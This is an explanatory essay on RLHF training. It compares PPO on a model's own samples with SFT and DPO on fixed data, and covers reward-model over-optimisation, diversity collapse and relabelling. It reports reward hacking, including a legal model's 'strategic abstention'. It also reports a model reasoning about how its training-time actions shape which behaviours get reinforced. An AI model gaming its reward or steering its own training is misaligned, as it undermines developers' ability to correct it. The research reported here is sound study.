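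The three-answer example has no early rise because, from the first round onward, C's error outweighs B's improvement. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the small reward models presumably scored most of the early changes correctly and made more errors on the later ones.

Bigger reward models and more comparisons both improved true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. One pass over four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one. True quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, even though a more capable model might seem better able to exploit a flawed score.

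Later work has mostly extended this result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. DPO also over-optimises even though it has no sampling loop, so over-optimisation does not require one. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes, and it can begin before training finishes one pass over the data.

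The reward can rise without quality improving first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while a separate measure of true reward stayed near zero. Over the second half of the run, the model's reward averaged 1.02 and the separate measure averaged 0.03. The model's answers grew longer, and the paper describes the learned behavior as strategic abstention.

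Evidence from real users is rarer. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They used online versions of DPO and GRPO instead of PPO, but these also train on fresh responses from the policy. For version 12, the reward model trained on user conversations scored the new responses higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time. This win rate had typically been between 50% and 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new responses higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test with users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

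Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the policy into responses that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Engagement is a product metric and a poor measure of answer quality, but the divergence has the same form as Gao's. Here the final judgement came from people's behaviour instead of another model.

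### What the penalty for drift changes

Without a penalty, the three-answer loop settles only when C has all the probability. The penalty for drifting from the reference model, with strength $\beta$, gives it an earlier resting point. As C becomes more common, its penalty grows and its net reward shrinks, until all three answers have the same net reward and the probabilities stop moving. At that point

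$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, C's share rises from 5% to 17%, 28% and 35% in the first three rounds and levels off at 42%. With InstructGPT's value of 0.02, it would end up at practically 100%, because the penalty would be much smaller than C's 2-point lead over B. Going from 5% to 100% makes C 20 times as likely, and the logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the penalty is $0.02 \times 3.0 = 0.06$.

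The penalty depends on how far C's probability has moved, regardless of whether C is good, so it restrains a discovery as much as an error. Even at $\beta = 1$, the mean true value falls from 0.20 to −0.14.

Gao and colleagues saw much the same thing. A penalty made true quality level off sooner, but at any distance from the starting policy, quality was no better than without one. They compare the effect to stopping the run early and warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Most of their runs used no penalty.

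In some tasks the penalty has another purpose. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive or vividly descriptive style, they asked labellers to judge only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

### Loss of diversity

As C gains probability, A and B lose it. After five rounds without a penalty, C has a probability of 96%, and a batch of 512 contains about 17 copies of B and 4 of A. With GRPO and groups of eight, 72% of the groups would contain only C, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

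Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, rises in the example from 0.75 to 1.08 over the first two rounds because the policy began with a strong preference for A. It then drops to 0.19 by the fifth round. In practice, a policy often starts with low entropy at most tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time it had stopped exploring.

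*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such a collapse follows from the objective itself, rather than from poor settings or a poor reward model, since it persists even under careful tuning. The three-answer example supports this. If B scored 2.9, barely less than C, C would still reach 95% of the probability, but it would take about 90 rounds instead of five. Maximising the average score gives no credit for keeping a second good answer, and among the usual training components, only the penalty for drift works against the narrowing.

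The narrowing can also spread from one prompt to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different answers that a model gave to its training questions during RL. As the model concentrated on the correct answers to questions it had solved, its answers to the unsolved questions also became less varied. It eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the original model did with the same number of attempts, which suggests that training on some questions affected its answers to others.

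Training on the policy's own samples is not the only cause of lost diversity, and sometimes it is not the main one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three related lines of models, all trained with RL with verifiable rewards. In the Instruct line, RL removed 37% of the base model's diversity on a set of school mathematics problems, the largest loss at any single stage apart from SFT. In the Think line, RL increased diversity on most tasks, probably because the earlier stages had already reduced it as far as it would go. The third line went straight to RL and kept at least 71% of the base model's diversity on every task, with a median of 94%. These results suggest that lost diversity is not a problem specific to PPO-style training, at least when a program checks the answers.

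### New labels for new responses

The error about C lasts because people don't review C again. The relabelling loop addresses this by showing them responses from the current policy. C appeared in only 21% of the pairs from the starting policy but in 91% of those from the policy after round 3, so even a small batch of new labels would probably expose the mistake. If it does, and the retrained reward model scores C at −1, three more rounds of the same update reduce C from 71% to 15% and raise B to 75%. The mean true value rises from −0.53 to 0.60.

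Ziegler and colleagues tested this with real labellers. They requested more of the new labels early in the PPO run, so that three-quarters of them were due by the halfway point. If the labellers fell behind, PPO paused. Each time the researchers retrained the reward model, they started again from the original language model and trained for one pass over all the labels collected so far.

On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with renewed labelling 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's text. The second policy's summaries were often inaccurate. On the style tasks, with 5,000 labels for each policy, labellers split evenly on positive style and 52 to 48 on descriptive style. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the difference may have been small because the style tasks needed so little data. A pretrained model can already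 recognise a cheerful sentence, so its reward model perhaps made fewer mistakes that the policy could exploit.

New labels correct the reward model's mistakes about what labellers prefer, but not the labellers' own errors of judgement. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers mostly copied whole sentences, and labellers preferred the results even to summaries written by people, possibly because some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. More labels from the same people would have reinforced the copying.

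InstructGPT relied much less on this loop, since most of its comparisons came from SFT models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied whether more rounds cure over-optimisation, using a policy of 410 million parameters and, like Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the larger model labelled the answers, and a newly trained small reward model guided another PPO run.

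True quality collapsed in the first round once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, but in the fourth round it stayed above zero even at those distances. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every design. The best results came from training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from the SFT model each round.

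Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, even with a better reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to lost entropy, and the three-answer example helps show why. After ten rounds with the wrong score, B would appear about once in every nine batches of 512. A corrected reward model would give B a high score, but the policy would seldom produce B. The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

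Developers seldom report in recent recipes how often they refresh a reward model, but Nie and colleagues do. Their reward models from late 2024 are dated 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December, 25 to 41 days apart. They trained each one on all the comparisons up to its date. They had good reason to keep retraining, since the September model's accuracy fell from 72.5% on its own batch to 57.2% on October's.

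In a chat product, the prompts go out of date as well. Meta's RL prompts were partial conversations, which include the model's own earlier replies. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% greater depth of engagement.

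Other developers get new scores without asking people each time. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes modern post-training as many rounds in which a reward model or a language model acting as judge scores new responses. He gives no typical number of rounds. A judge model can assess every new batch, but if it consistently misses some kind of error, repeated rounds will favour answers that contain that error.

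*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model continuously. Its reward model receives the policy's internal activations as an extra input, so the scoring can adapt as the policy changes. In one of its examples, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The activations on over-optimised responses differed from those on normal ones, which suggests that some errors can be detected before new human labels arrive.

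### Models that reason about their own training

PPO trains a policy on its own responses, so the policy's behaviour changes the training data, which can't happen with a fixed set of demonstrations. If the policy avoids a certain kind of response during training, for whatever reason, its reward never contributes to an update. A model that reasons about training can therefore influence which of its behaviours training reinforces.

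*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account in deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, found this while reading transcripts of ordinary evaluations that did not mention training. The model appeared to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals, but the same reasoning could preserve goals that the developers would want to remove.

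## The case for training on the model's own responses

Training a policy on its own responses risks magnifying a flaw in the reward model, but researchers have several reasons to do it. One comes from the mathematics of maximising a reward. The others are that good answers alone may not teach a model how to carry on after a mistake, which of its own tendencies are bad, or when to answer "I don't know".

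### Expected reward is an average over the policy's own answers

PPO tries to raise the average score of whatever the policy writes. For a single prompt, that average is

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

An update changes the probabilities in this sum and leaves the scores alone. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the whole sum is again an average over the policy's answers:

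$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)].$$

Here $A$ is the score minus a baseline, as in REINFORCE. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the gradient, because the probabilities always add up to 1. SFT instead follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)],$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, all weighted equally.

The earlier policy with three possible answers makes the contrast concrete. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each answer, and raising a number makes that answer more likely. The gradients for the three numbers are:

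| | A (scores 0) | B (scores 1) | C (scores 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Gradient of expected reward | −0.28 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| SFT gradient, with B as the demonstration | −0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

SFT lowers C, the best answer, only because it is not B. The reward gradient raises C almost as much as B, although the policy produces C a fifth as often as B.

These figures hold only for the current probabilities. After two rounds of the earlier example, the correct gradient for B is −0.16. A developer who kept using the original batch of answers, with their original advantages, would still compute 0.15 and push B up instead of down. Training to maximise the average score therefore needs samples from the current policy or some correction for using older ones.

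This part of the case is a derivation, so experiments cannot refute it, but they can test whether a learned score is a better guide to quality than likelihood. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with summaries of Reddit posts. For pairs of summaries from their PPO-trained models, the log-probability under a supervised model agreed with the labellers' choice at most half the time, while the reward model agreed 62% of the time. Making the supervised model larger did not reliably improve its agreement.

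### Covering the demonstrations or concentrating on high scores

SFT and PPO can also both be written as minimising a KL divergence, but in opposite directions. For SFT, let $p_D$ be the distribution of answers that the demonstrators would write. Then

$$\text{KL}(p_D \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_D}[\log p_D(y) - \log \pi(y)].$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is the SFT loss. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the loss this way for answers sampled from a teacher model, and *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same connection for expert demonstrations.

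For PPO, the relevant target is the resting point of training with a penalty for drift, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the penalised objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Since $Z$ is a constant, maximising the left side means minimising $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy is now the first argument of the divergence, so the average is over the policy's own answers.

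The direction matters when the policy cannot match its target exactly. Suppose the target gives each of two good answers a probability of 49.5% and a bad answer 1%, and the policy has to settle for one of two compromises:

| | First good answer | Second good answer | Bad answer | KL(target ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out policy | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
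| Narrow policy | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The SFT direction favours the spread-out policy, which can produce everything the demonstrators wrote but gives a bad answer 30% of the time. The PPO direction favours the narrow policy, which almost never gives one of the good answers but rarely gives the bad one. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this second pattern as mode-seeking, meaning that training strongly penalises outputs that are unlikely under the target but barely penalises the policy for good answers it never tries.

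For a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, the narrow policy may well be preferable. Covering everything is also a drawback when some demonstrations are poor, because maximum likelihood training puts probability on those too, as Stiennon and colleagues note. The contrast is easy to overstate, though, because a policy that could match its target exactly would bring both divergences to zero. The two methods also have different targets. With a penalty as light as InstructGPT's, PPO's target is itself very narrow, so much of the policy's narrowness comes from the reward.

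### Why a human answer does not fit into PPO's update

PPO requires the probability with which an answer's author wrote each token, because that is the denominator of its importance ratio. The training program stores this probability for every response the policy generates, but nobody knows it for a contractor's answer. OpenAI therefore couldn't simply add its 13,000 demonstrations to PPO's batches, even though a reward model can score them as easily as the policy's own responses.

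Knowing the contractor's probability of writing an answer would not help much either. Suppose the policy has a one in a million chance of writing a particular human answer, and the contractor had a one in a hundred chance of writing it. The ratio for the whole response is 0.0001, so the answer would have almost no influence on training. A developer could instead treat the answer as if the policy had written it. The ratio would then start at 1, and the answer would count as much as any rollout. This is effectively SFT weighted by quality, which may be useful, but it no longer estimates the gradient of the policy's average score.

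Zhang and colleagues derived a reward from demonstrations, without any preference data. They first ran SFT on the demonstrations, then scored each response by the log of the ratio of its probability under the SFT model to its probability under the original pretrained model. Responses that SFT had made more likely therefore scored higher. PPO then trained the policy on its own responses with this reward. For Mistral-7B, the average over four groups of benchmarks rose from 29.96 after SFT to 32.43 after PPO. Results for Llama 3 8B were mixed. Its score on a test of instruction following rose from 28% to 41%, but its score on one version of a graduate-level science test fell from 26% to 18%. The PPO stage also used prompts from a second dataset that SFT had not used, so some of the gain may come from the extra prompts.

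### Practising on its own mistakes

In use, the model must continue its own text, including any mistakes, but SFT never trains it to do this. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and people who train robots ran into it long before chatbots existed. For example, recordings of a driver who never leaves the lane don't show how to steer back into it.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how errors can compound when a controller copies an expert. Suppose the controller errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets. Over a task of $T$ steps, with a penalty of at most 1 per step, an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell shows that the controller's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$, and some tasks do show this quadratic growth. One factor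 of $T$ arises because each step is another chance to err, and the other because a single error can lead to unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts by training the learner on the expert's own runs. The learner then repeatedly acts, has the expert label every situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken, and trains on all the data so far. The extra cost is now about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the learner reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If the expert cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the old one. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*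 (2026) states the corresponding condition for language models, that the expert's advice in the learner's situations has to be worth following.

If a language model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each token, 63% of its 100-token answers will contain at least one mistake. If each mistake spoiled every token after it, a 100-token answer would have 37 bad tokens on average, and a 200-token answer would have 114. If the model recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 1 and 2.

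Like DAgger, PPO trains on text the policy produced itself, but it has no expert to supply the right next token, only a score at the end. A response that goes wrong and recovers can still score higher than one that never recovers, so PPO can teach recovery. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Ranzato and colleagues, who proposed in 2015 to use reinforcement learning against exposure bias.

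### Whether a slip ruins a text

Models drift when they continue their own writing. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured this in a student model that handles both images and text. On 1,000 held-out examples longer than 100 tokens, it added up the student's divergence from its teacher, once as the student continued the reference text and once as it continued its own. The gap between the two totals widened as the text grew longer. The widening gap is a sign of exposure bias, although text that differs from the teacher's is not necessarily worse.

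Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of errors more directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. The researchers then rewrote the history to include a chosen share of wrong totals. They counted a later step as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, did worse when the history contained errors.

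Qwen3 models that use RL-trained reasoning were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The case for PPO would predict this, but Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations. RL may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the models may have been unaffected because they worked out each turn afresh, without referring back to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without such reasoning, which supports the second explanation.

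Most slips in ordinary prose are much less serious than a wrong running total. A clumsy synonym, for example, does no harm to the next paragraph. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that reliability depends mostly on those. If every token in a 100-token answer has a 1% error rate, 63% of answers contain a slip, but if 9 of the tokens are decisive, only 9% of answers contain a decisive slip. Decisive tokens are probably harder than the rest, though, and 37% of answers contain a decisive slip if the error rate on those tokens is 5%. Arbuzov and colleagues draw on other people's results and did not measure error rates themselves, so these numbers only show how much the risk of a serious error depends on which tokens matter.

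The quadratic bound also has a theoretical weakness. It is based on the rate of wrong actions at individual steps, but SFT minimises logarithmic loss. Summed over an answer, that loss is the negative log-probability of the whole answer, so a low loss constrains whole answers as well as single tokens. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) used this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* to prove that the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with length, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the model can represent the expert. The reward condition holds when a reward model gives one bounded score per response. Under both conditions, methods such as DAgger have no general advantage. The researchers found no penalty for longer tasks in experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, and little in small-scale text generation.

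A language model, particularly a small one, may not be able to represent its demonstrators' behavior. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that error can then grow with response length, even when the network could have represented a much closer match. Switching to DAgger does not solve this, because the limit applies to any method that sums a separate imitation loss for each token, including online methods. PPO instead optimizes a single score for each response, so the theorem does not show whether it would do better.

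Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct practical test in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. They combined the skills of several specialist teachers in one student, either by SFT on the teachers' correct answers or by on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own text. One set of tasks required long sequences of actions in a simulated household, a web shop and a database, where compounding errors should do the most damage. With an 8-billion-parameter student, SFT recovered 99.0% of the teachers' gains on these tasks and on-policy distillation recovered 99.3%. Training took 18 GPU-hours for SFT and 416 for on-policy distillation.

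Earlier studies had found larger advantages from training on the student's own text, and Xie and colleagues reproduced four of them. In one, the advantage shrank from 8.8 points to 0.5 once they tuned SFT's learning rate and removed incorrect teacher answers. In another, an advantage of 2.8 points remained. Using a much larger teacher did not help the on-policy method either. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 8-billion-parameter teachers, SFT recovered 99% of the gains on the agent tasks and on-policy distillation recovered 73%, though the student lost more of its other abilities with SFT.

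These students copied teachers instead of maximising a reward, so the results do not show conclusively what PPO gains from training on its own samples. But they do make compounding error a weak reason to prefer those samples. A model trained on a teacher's text can still write well when continuing its own, at least when the demonstrations are good and the training is well tuned.

### Learning which answers are bad

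A demonstration gives the policy one good answer but doesn't identify which of the policy's own likely answers are bad. In the earlier table, SFT on B lowers A by 0.70 and C by 0.05, in proportion to how common they are and regardless of their quality. Sampling from the policy produces its common bad answers, so negative advantages can make them rarer.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested how much of the benefit of RL comes from penalising incorrect answers. It trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems, testing rewards for correct answers and penalties for incorrect ones separately. Training with penalties alone improved on the base model's results, whether the model had one attempt at a problem or as many as 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Training with rewards alone improved accuracy on the first attempt but reduced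 the share of problems solved within many attempts, because the answers became less varied.

A penalty takes probability away from a wrong answer without specifying where it should go. The same paper finds that it goes to the other answers roughly in proportion to how likely they already were. In the three-answer policy, penalising one sample of A changes A's number by −0.30, B's by 0.25 and C's by 0.05. B gains five times as much as C only because it was already five times as likely. Penalties can therefore work well if the model's second most likely answer is good, but if its alternatives are all poor, a penalty would just move it from one mistake to another.

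The policy's own errors may also be unusually informative. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that a model learns much more from near misses than from wrong answers picked at random. A policy's samples are likely to include near misses, because it samples answers that it gives a reasonable probability. But developers can also collect such answers once and keep them. Each preference pair used for DPO includes a rejected response, so this argument counts against demonstrations more than against fixed data in general.

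SFT can still learn something useful from responses with wrong answers. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) ran SFT on 19,000 responses from a reasoning model, all with incorrect final answers. The resulting 14-billion-parameter model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training on the same number of correct responses gave results another 5% to 10% better across the benchmarks. The incorrect responses contained useful habits, such as checking earlier steps and trying another approach.

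### Learning when to admit ignorance

John Schulman, the PPO paper's first author, gave another argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley, about questions that a model has to answer from memory. The language researcher Yoav Goldberg developed it in a note the same year. Suppose a demonstration correctly names José Raúl Capablanca as the winner of the 1911 chess tournament in San Sebastián. If the model already knows this, SFT teaches it to report what it knows. If it doesn't, SFT still makes the name more likely, and the model may learn more generally to produce a plausible name whenever someone asks for one. If the demonstration instead reads "I don't know" and the model does know, SFT teaches it to withhold the answer. The writer cannot avoid both errors without knowing what the model knows.

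Scoring the model's own answers avoids the problem in principle. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −2. If the policy gets a question right in 90% of its attempts, answering scores 0.7 on average, so training favours answering. If it gets the question right only 30% of the time, answering averages −1.1, and training favours admitting ignorance. The break-even point is a success rate of two-thirds. The scores reflect how often the policy is right, so nobody has to tell it which questions it knows. To apply this to new questions, however, the policy needs some internal sign of its uncertainty.

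The argument also requires a judge that can recognise wrong answers. If the judge scores half of them as correct, the break-even point falls from two-thirds to one-third, and the policy learns to guess more. If it scores them all as correct, guessing always earns more than admitting ignorance. A reward model learns from labellers who may not have checked the facts, so RLHF could reinforce confident invention as easily as discourage it. The argument therefore applies better when the judge is a program that compares answers with a known solution.

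Stiennon and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They criticize the likelihood objective for treating a made-up fact the same as a different choice of synonym, and their PPO-trained models received higher accuracy ratings than the supervised ones. Their reward model could also detect some factual errors. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger version scored the original higher 97% of the time. But the model and the labeller can both check a summary's facts against the post, so the experiment does not show whether PPO helps a model judge its own memory.

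The same study illustrates the harm that Schulman had in mind. Labellers often preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary in a widely used dataset. The researchers examined 20 cases of strong preference, and in 10 the human summary contained information that was not in the article. The summaries were probably highlights from news websites, whose writers knew more than the article said. A model that learns to imitate them has to add facts that it has no source for.

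Developers can respond to this without PPO. They can sample a model's answers, check them, and write "I don't know" demonstrations only for the questions it gets wrong. The resulting dataset is fixed, but it depends on what that model knows and would suit another model less well. The argument is therefore a reason to check the model's answers before writing its training data, but not a reason to collect fresh samples in every cycle.

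### The summarisation study

In 2020, many readers found the results of Stiennon and colleagues more convincing than any argument. Labellers preferred summaries from a PPO-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model did better still. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries an overall rating of 7 out of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

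Some of the PPO models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, which labellers tended to like. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. With length held equal, labellers still preferred the larger PPO model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. The PPO models also transferred to news articles without further training, and the larger one nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

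It is harder to say why PPO won, because the supervised and PPO models differed in several ways:

| | Supervised model | PPO model |
|---|---|---|
| Text used in the final training stage | Summaries by Reddit users | The policy's own summaries |
| Training signal | The next token of each summary | A score for the whole summary |
| Human data | Summaries for about 117,000 posts | The same summaries, plus about 65,000 comparisons |

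The additional human data also came from different people. Reddit users had written the demonstrations for their own posts, without instructions from OpenAI. The comparisons came from paid labellers whom the researchers trained, monitored and sometimes dismissed, and labellers following the same instructions judged the final summaries. Only the PPO model was therefore trained on data that reflected the evaluation standard. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have required a similar amount of labeller time for writing high-quality demonstrations. They did not collect these because it would have cost too much.

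Another of their experiments suggests that the reward model's scores mattered more than PPO's repeated updates. In best-of-N sampling, the supervised model writes several summaries and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, with no further training. Labellers found these summaries about as good as PPO's when the two had the same average reward. Best-of-N still depends on sampling from the model.

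On-policy distillation makes it easier to compare training on fixed and sampled text, because the same teacher can supervise both. But *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* points out that two things usually still change together. The student trains on its own text instead of the teacher's, and it also learns from everything the teacher would do there, whereas SFT uses only the teacher's correct answers. Either change could explain a difference in the results.

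## The case for training on fixed data

PPO needs four networks, a lot of tuning and a slow round of text generation in every cycle. Its critics argue that developers can pursue the same objective with preference pairs collected in advance. They also point out that the policy's own responses contain no new human judgement, and that a policy cannot learn from good answers it never produces. These arguments support fixed data in general, including answers from a stronger model, and some of them give little support to human-written demonstrations in particular.

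### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The derivation of their method, DPO, starts from the policy at which PPO with a penalty for drift would come to rest:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

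Computing $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, would mean summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Putting the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss for one comparison:

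$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{better}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{better}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward model's loss again, with the policy's log-ratios as the scores. We can check this with the earlier policy that had three possible answers. With $\beta = 1$, its probabilities started at 70%, 25% and 5% and settled at 29%, 29% and 42%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are −0.87, 0.13 and 2.13. B's is 1 higher than A's and C's is 2 higher than B's, the same differences as in the original scores of 0, 1 and 3.

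Each DPO update raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one. The update is weaker for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Its weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and 0.12 once the better response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the worse one's.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on the Reddit summaries and human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 study, starting both from the same 6-billion-parameter SFT model. GPT-4, as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The PPO baseline may have been weak, though. On a second task, dialogue, the researchers tested a publicly available PPO model and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat an untuned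 model less than half its size. This suggests that PPO's results depended heavily on running it well, which is part of the argument for a simpler method.

Fixed pairs are also easy to accumulate. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model with 10,000 fixed pairs and got a 12.7% win rate against GPT-3.5 on difficult user requests. With 100,000 fixed pairs, the win rate was 14.9%. When they trained on the first 10,000 fixed pairs and then on 10,000 fresh ones from the policy, it was 14.6%. Each fresh pair helped more on average, but a developer with a large collection of fixed pairs could get a similar win rate without fresh ones.

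### What the preference pairs have to cover

DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, but the argument assumes that the comparisons cover the responses that matter. Suppose labellers compared A with B but never saw C. The DPO loss then depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A policy that gives A and B 47.5% each and C 5% has the same loss as one that gives A and B 5% each and C 90%. Training on A and B could still make C more or less likely, because the same parameters determine all three probabilities, but that shift would not affect the loss.

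Rafailov and colleagues reduce this risk by using the SFT model as the reference model, on the assumption that it also generated the pairs. If developers have only pairs from another model, they first run SFT on the preferred responses to bring the reference model closer to the data. Even then, the pairs match the policy's responses less closely as training changes the policy.

The best defense of PPO is that its drift penalty applies to whatever the policy generates. If C became common, it would appear in the batches, and the penalty would count against it. This protection is only partial, because a reward model trained only on A and B has to extrapolate to score C. With a penalty as light as InstructGPT's, a high score would be enough to make C the usual answer.

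### Sampling adds no human judgement

Scoring a fresh response with a fixed reward model adds no new human judgement. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study, for example, the reward model's million scores could contain no more human judgement than the 65,000 comparisons it was trained on.

Information theory makes this precise. Let $H$ stand for what the labellers prefer, $D$ for their comparisons, $r$ for the reward model and $\pi$ for the policy after PPO. Apart from the pretrained model, which DPO uses too, and random numbers, the reward model learns about $H$ only through $D$, and the policy learns about it only through $r$. The data processing inequality then gives

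$$I(H; \pi) \le I(H; r) \le I(H; D),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Each step can lose information about people's preferences, and none can add any. DPO goes from $D$ to the policy in one step, so it skips a stage at which information could disappear. On this view, PPO uses more computation to learn from a degraded copy of the same data.

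*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* strengthens the objection by proving that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policies under two conditions, regardless of how well the comparisons cover the possible responses. The first is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scorings, with a policy's log-ratios counting as its scores. The second is that training finds the exact optimum for both methods. The first condition is plausible because developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network and even the same starting parameters.

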